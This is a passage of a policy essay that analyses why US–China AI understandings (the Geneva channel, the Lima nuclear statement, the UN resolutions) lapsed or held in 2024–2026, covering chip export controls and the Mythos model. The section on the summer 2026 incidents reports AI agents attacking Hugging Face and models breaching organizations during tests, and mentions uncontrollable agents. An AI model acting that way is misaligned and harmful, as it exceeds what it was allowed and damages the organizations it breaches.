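The Action Plan supports this. One heading on the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* page is "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies". *National Security and the AI Action Plan*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, quotes the plan's complaint that such bodies have promoted "burdensome regulations" and vague codes of conduct, and reads this as partly reflecting the administration's usual preference for bilateral or American-led arrangements. But Steptoe adds that the plan called for robust American participation in these bodies to keep China from filling the gap. The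 administration's votes in 2026 were harsher than the plan's position.

The contrast was sharpest in September 2026. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for China and the United States to notify each other of AI incidents. Two days later Trump told the General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg reported.

Trump seems to object to bodies in which rivals could help write rules for American companies, but he accepts some other multilateral arrangements. In Manila on 17 November, he announced a joint effort with India, Japan and Australia to speed up the use of AI, including more than $85 million for the region, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China* (2026). That effort was about spreading the technology, and none of the partners was a rival.

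Rivalry with China may account for part of this. In July 2026 Beijing launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. American officials who already distrusted global governance of AI now had a reason to see it as a Chinese project. We can't easily tell how much of their opposition at the UN comes from dislike of the institution and how much from dislike of China's influence in it, because American officials complain about both in their statements there.

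The Geneva channel is the main difficulty for this explanation. It was bilateral, two presidents had authorised it, and it imposed no rules, so Trump's officials should have been comfortable with it, but they ignored it for 16 months. A preference for dealing with leaders explains where they chose to talk about AI in 2026, but not why they wanted to talk.

### Chips and safety

Others think the channel was already failing under Biden because China cared more about American export controls than about AI risk. Their main evidence is the Chinese delegation's complaints in Geneva. A week after that meeting, RSIS (2024) expected the controls to remain a source of tension and thought AI talks could not be fully separated from the rest of US–China relations.

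The Chinese argument is that Washington says it wants to work with China to make AI safer but also tries to slow China's AI industry, so officials in Beijing can reasonably wonder whether "safety" is a second way of slowing it. Fudan University's researchers therefore call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the dialogue. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* describes a recent op-ed in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade.

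Chinese officials made related complaints in November 2026. On 13 November, Wang Yi told American visitors that he opposed stretching the idea of security too far, according to the Vietnamese news article *Trung Quốc* (Minh Phương, 2026). Four days later, Guo called the chip controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organization, had similarly warned the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

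In June 2026 Washington also began restricting the models themselves. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, describe an export control order of 12 June that limited foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and to Fable, a version with extra safeguards. The government later lifted the limits on Fable 5 but restricted the more capable Mythos 5 to approved American users. Anthropic had already refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to Mythos. Chinese engineers therefore could not check their own systems for security holes with the kind of model that had alarmed both countries.

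On the American side, Singer argues that Washington should reject "chips for safety" in 2026, as it did in 2024. He offers little defense of this position, but his case for talks suggests a reason. A dangerous model built in any country can do harm anywhere, and China has begun to take the danger seriously for its own reasons. He cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which developed its own tests for extreme risks and got results that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called similar to his company's. If China already has reasons to manage these risks, the United States does not need to offer chips in return. The trade would also be lopsided, because Washington could not take back chips it had delivered, while a Chinese promise about safety would be hard to check.

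MacCarthy and Schonander also oppose any such trade, but they say that in return Washington should not use the safety talks to hold back Chinese models or to press China to give up open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify. This answers part of the Chinese complaint but leaves the chip controls in place. It is easier for the United States, which imposes those controls, to call them a separate matter than it is for China.

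China does not seem to have made relief from the controls a condition of every agreement. Wang agreed to a second round of talks in August 2024, and Xi affirmed human control of nuclear use that November, with no known concession on chips. The dispute over the controls probably did make the talks unpleasant and unproductive.

The events of 2025 and 2026 superficially resemble the bargain Singer opposes. In 2025 Trump said he would allow sales of Nvidia's powerful H200 chips to China, with the US government taking a 25 percent cut, according to *Trump's Advisers Are at War Over China Ahead of Xi Summit*, a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times. Around the time of the May summit, Reuters reported that the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 chips each. Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks the same week.

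But China never bought the chips in large numbers. The Fudan University article explains that the chips had to pass through the United States for testing, which raised fears of tampering, and that accepting the American cut would have meant accepting Washington's authority over the supply chain. China also wanted to build its own chip industry. By 17 November Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China. It seems unlikely that Beijing agreed to the dialogue to get chips it then declined, though it may have wanted export controls eased in some other way. Looser controls were still among Xi's main requests in September.

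The opposite happened on 16 November, when the Commerce Department tightened the controls three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Overseas data centres serving customers in China now had to identify their end users before they could get the chips, and sales to Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries needed more licences. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rules went against the leaders' understandings, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. Xi still received Trump that week and called for more coordination on AI safety.

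That counts against a strict link between chips and safety, but it is only a partial test, because a president hosting a summit has many reasons not to cancel it. A working meeting between officials, like the one in Geneva, is much easier to postpone.

### Disagreement inside the US government

The new chip rule came out of a dispute within Trump's cabinet. Bessent had spent months pushing for tougher action, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Greer also favoured a more restrictive approach. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who oversees chip policy, wanted a looser one. Bessent won only hours before he and Trump left for Asia, the Los Angeles Times reported. Asked about the dispute, Trump described one view as not wanting "to insult China" and the other as getting "down and dirty", and said "you can't say either is wrong or right".

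The official who ran the AI talks with China was also a leading advocate of denying it chips. Remler thought Bessent was signalling that working with Beijing on AI risks was a priority, but not at the expense of national security. Frudd reported that Bessent made the same distinction after Shenzhen, when he called the AI race and limits on military AI "two very different" things.

American officials repeatedly said that export controls were not up for negotiation, but Beijing had some reason to doubt them. After the May summit, Trump called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "very good negotiating chip", and Rubio then had to insist that such sales were not negotiable. A Chinese official who saw this would sensibly keep asking about Nvidia, whatever Bessent said. This is a drawback of Trump's personal style of diplomacy, even if that style also made the AI talks possible.

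The cabinet dispute was more about chips than about whether to hold AI talks. Members of Congress disagreed about the talks, though not along party lines. In Semafor's *Debatable*, published after the May summit, the Republican James Lankford supported them and the Democrat Andy Kim was open to them. Another Democrat, Richard Blumenthal, saw no path to cooperation and thought talks would probably lead to theft of intellectual property. Three senators are a small sample, but loyalty to Biden or Trump does not seem to have decided their views.

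### Too little to keep or to break

The understandings may have fared differently because they required different amounts of the two governments, though none required much. MacCarthy and Schonander argue that the Lima statement required little because each country had decided for itself to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, and the two governments negotiated only the "timing and context of the announcement". A government that would have kept humans in control anyway can keep such a pledge without changing its behavior, and it gains nothing by breaking it.

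The UN resolutions mostly encouraged governments to do things they could do in their own way, so leaving them in place also required no effort. But to keep the Geneva channel going, someone had to propose a date, choose a delegation and persuade busy officials to attend. No office in Washington was responsible for the next meeting and officials in Beijing saw no urgency, so the channel lapsed.

Kimmel, a former American diplomat, gives several examples of how contacts of this kind fail. China suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023, the US defence secretary tried to call his counterpart on a crisis line, and the Chinese military did not connect the call. A government can show anger by cancelling a meeting or ignoring a call, but it would gain little from announcing that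 it no longer wanted humans to control its nuclear weapons.

Kimmel also asked seven former US officials and six participants in unofficial AI talks to rate 12 possible subjects for a dialogue. The former officials gave better than even odds of meaningful progress to only two, nuclear risk and using new AI models to repair flaws in open-source software. Kimmel found most of these people through professional contacts, and they already knew that Biden and Xi had agreed on nuclear use, so the survey is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests the two governments chose the nuclear pledge partly because it was feasible.

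Of the five explanations, this one comes closest to the pattern across all three understandings, but it would have fitted other outcomes nearly as well. If Trump had disowned the Lima statement in a speech, we could have said that a pledge with no obligations was easy to reject. It also doesn't explain why the United States bothered to vote against the UN's scientific panel. The promises of 2026 were not much more demanding than those of 2024, so thinness alone can't explain why the two governments wanted to make them.

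### Mythos and the incidents of summer 2026

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos had found previously unknown weaknesses in software and that it would not release the model publicly. MacCarthy and Schonander call this the turning point for the talks. On 6 May, the Wall Street Journal reported that both governments were considering putting AI on the agenda in Beijing and that Bessent was leading the American side, according to Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI*.

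American officials told the Los Angeles Times that alarm in both capitals over Mythos had prompted the discussions. Bessent said on Fox Business before the summit that the previous month had brought "a step change in the power of one large language model". These statements are better evidence of the connection than the dates alone, although officials had an interest in presenting their change of mind as a response to new facts.

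On the day he announced the talks, Bessent gave another reason for them. He said the United States could have "wholesome discussions" with China because it was "in the lead" (Avcioglu, 2026, *US can hold AI talks with China*). That cannot explain the timing, because Trump had already described the United States as the global leader in AI in his January 2025 order, and no talks followed. Bessent was probably reassuring sceptics at home that talking to Beijing was not a sign of weakness.

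There is less evidence that Mythos changed minds in Beijing. The claim that the alarm was shared comes from American officials. Guo's public explanation, as TAG24 reported it, was that the two powers should make AI serve human progress, and the report does not quote him mentioning any model. Remler said many Chinese technologists were impressed by Mythos "to the point of despair", but he was describing their fear of falling behind. The Fudan researchers did list Mythos among the developments that gave the two governments a practical reason to talk.

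China was also interested in working with the United States on AI before Mythos appeared. The Chinese foreign ministry's account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), records that on 30 October 2025 Xi named AI as an area where the countries could work together, along with telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and asked the responsible departments to strengthen their dialogue. This was not a formal offer to resume the Geneva talks, and the account does not list AI among the areas, such as trade and energy, where the two presidents agreed to cooperate. But Xi's remarks suggest that the larger change in the spring of 2026 was in Washington.

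The summer's incidents came too late to have caused the May agreement. According to OpenAI's August technical report, its AI agents probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers only on 20 July, more than two months after the presidents had agreed to talk. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. If American officials had learned of those breaches early, that might have influenced the May decision, but there is no evidence that they did.

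The incidents did not cause the September meeting either. On 22 July, two days after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, AsiaOne published *US, China to hold AI talks in September, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in which five people said the talks would take place in September. Reuters described the talks as a result of the May summit.

The incidents may have changed the agenda. In May, Bessent spoke mainly of keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he was open to discussing "shared risks". *US, China to open AI, trade talks* linked the discussion of guardrails that weekend to reports of security breaches involving AI models. By late September, Bessent's list of possible subjects included AI agents that nobody could control, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for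 global governance*.

Even the idea of an incident channel, however, predated the attack on Hugging Face. American officials had told the Los Angeles Times in May that they were exploring an emergency channel for AI, and the attack gave them a concrete example of what it might be for.

New dangers made the Trump administration more willing to talk to China but no more willing to accept UN rules, so danger alone does not explain American policy. On 23 September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the Security Council for shared international rules. The next morning Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

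### What the record favours

No single explanation covers all three understandings, but three explanations work well together. The Lima statement and the 2024 resolutions required so little that neither government needed to reject them. Trump's opposition to global rules explains why the US voted as it did at the UN and chose a bilateral dialogue in 2026. Mythos is the best available explanation for why his officials wanted that dialogue at that point.

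The dispute over chips helps explain what happened to the Geneva channel, which was already weak when Trump inherited it. It explains less about 2026, when the two governments kept talking whether chip controls were loosened or tightened. Trump's administration had new priorities and little interest in the old talks, which was enough to let them lapse without any decision to end them. The idea that he simply discarded Biden's work has the least support.

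The effect of Mythos is hard to separate from other changes in the same months. Trump's trip to Beijing was planned before Anthropic announced the model, and summits always create pressure to announce something. A summit alone was not enough, since the one in Busan produced no AI talks. But by May 2026 Washington had also begun to allow some chip sales, and David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had moved to an advisory council in March. The Fudan University article partly attributes Bessent's prominence on AI to that move. Nobody has shown that Sacks obstructed talks with China, but the reversal came within weeks of his departure. Minutes of the White House discussions in April would help show which of these factors mattered most.

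Responsibility for the lost second round is just as hard to divide between Beijing, which was in no hurry, and the two American administrations. China might have accepted a date in 2025 if Trump's officials had proposed one, but they are not known to have done so.

The meeting reportedly planned for 27 November 2026 could still change the assessment of the chip dispute. If Chinese officials stayed away because of the rule issued on 16 November, export controls affected the safety talks more than the rest of the record suggests. If they came and discussed model testing while the rule stood, Beijing was willing to talk about safety without an easing of chip controls.
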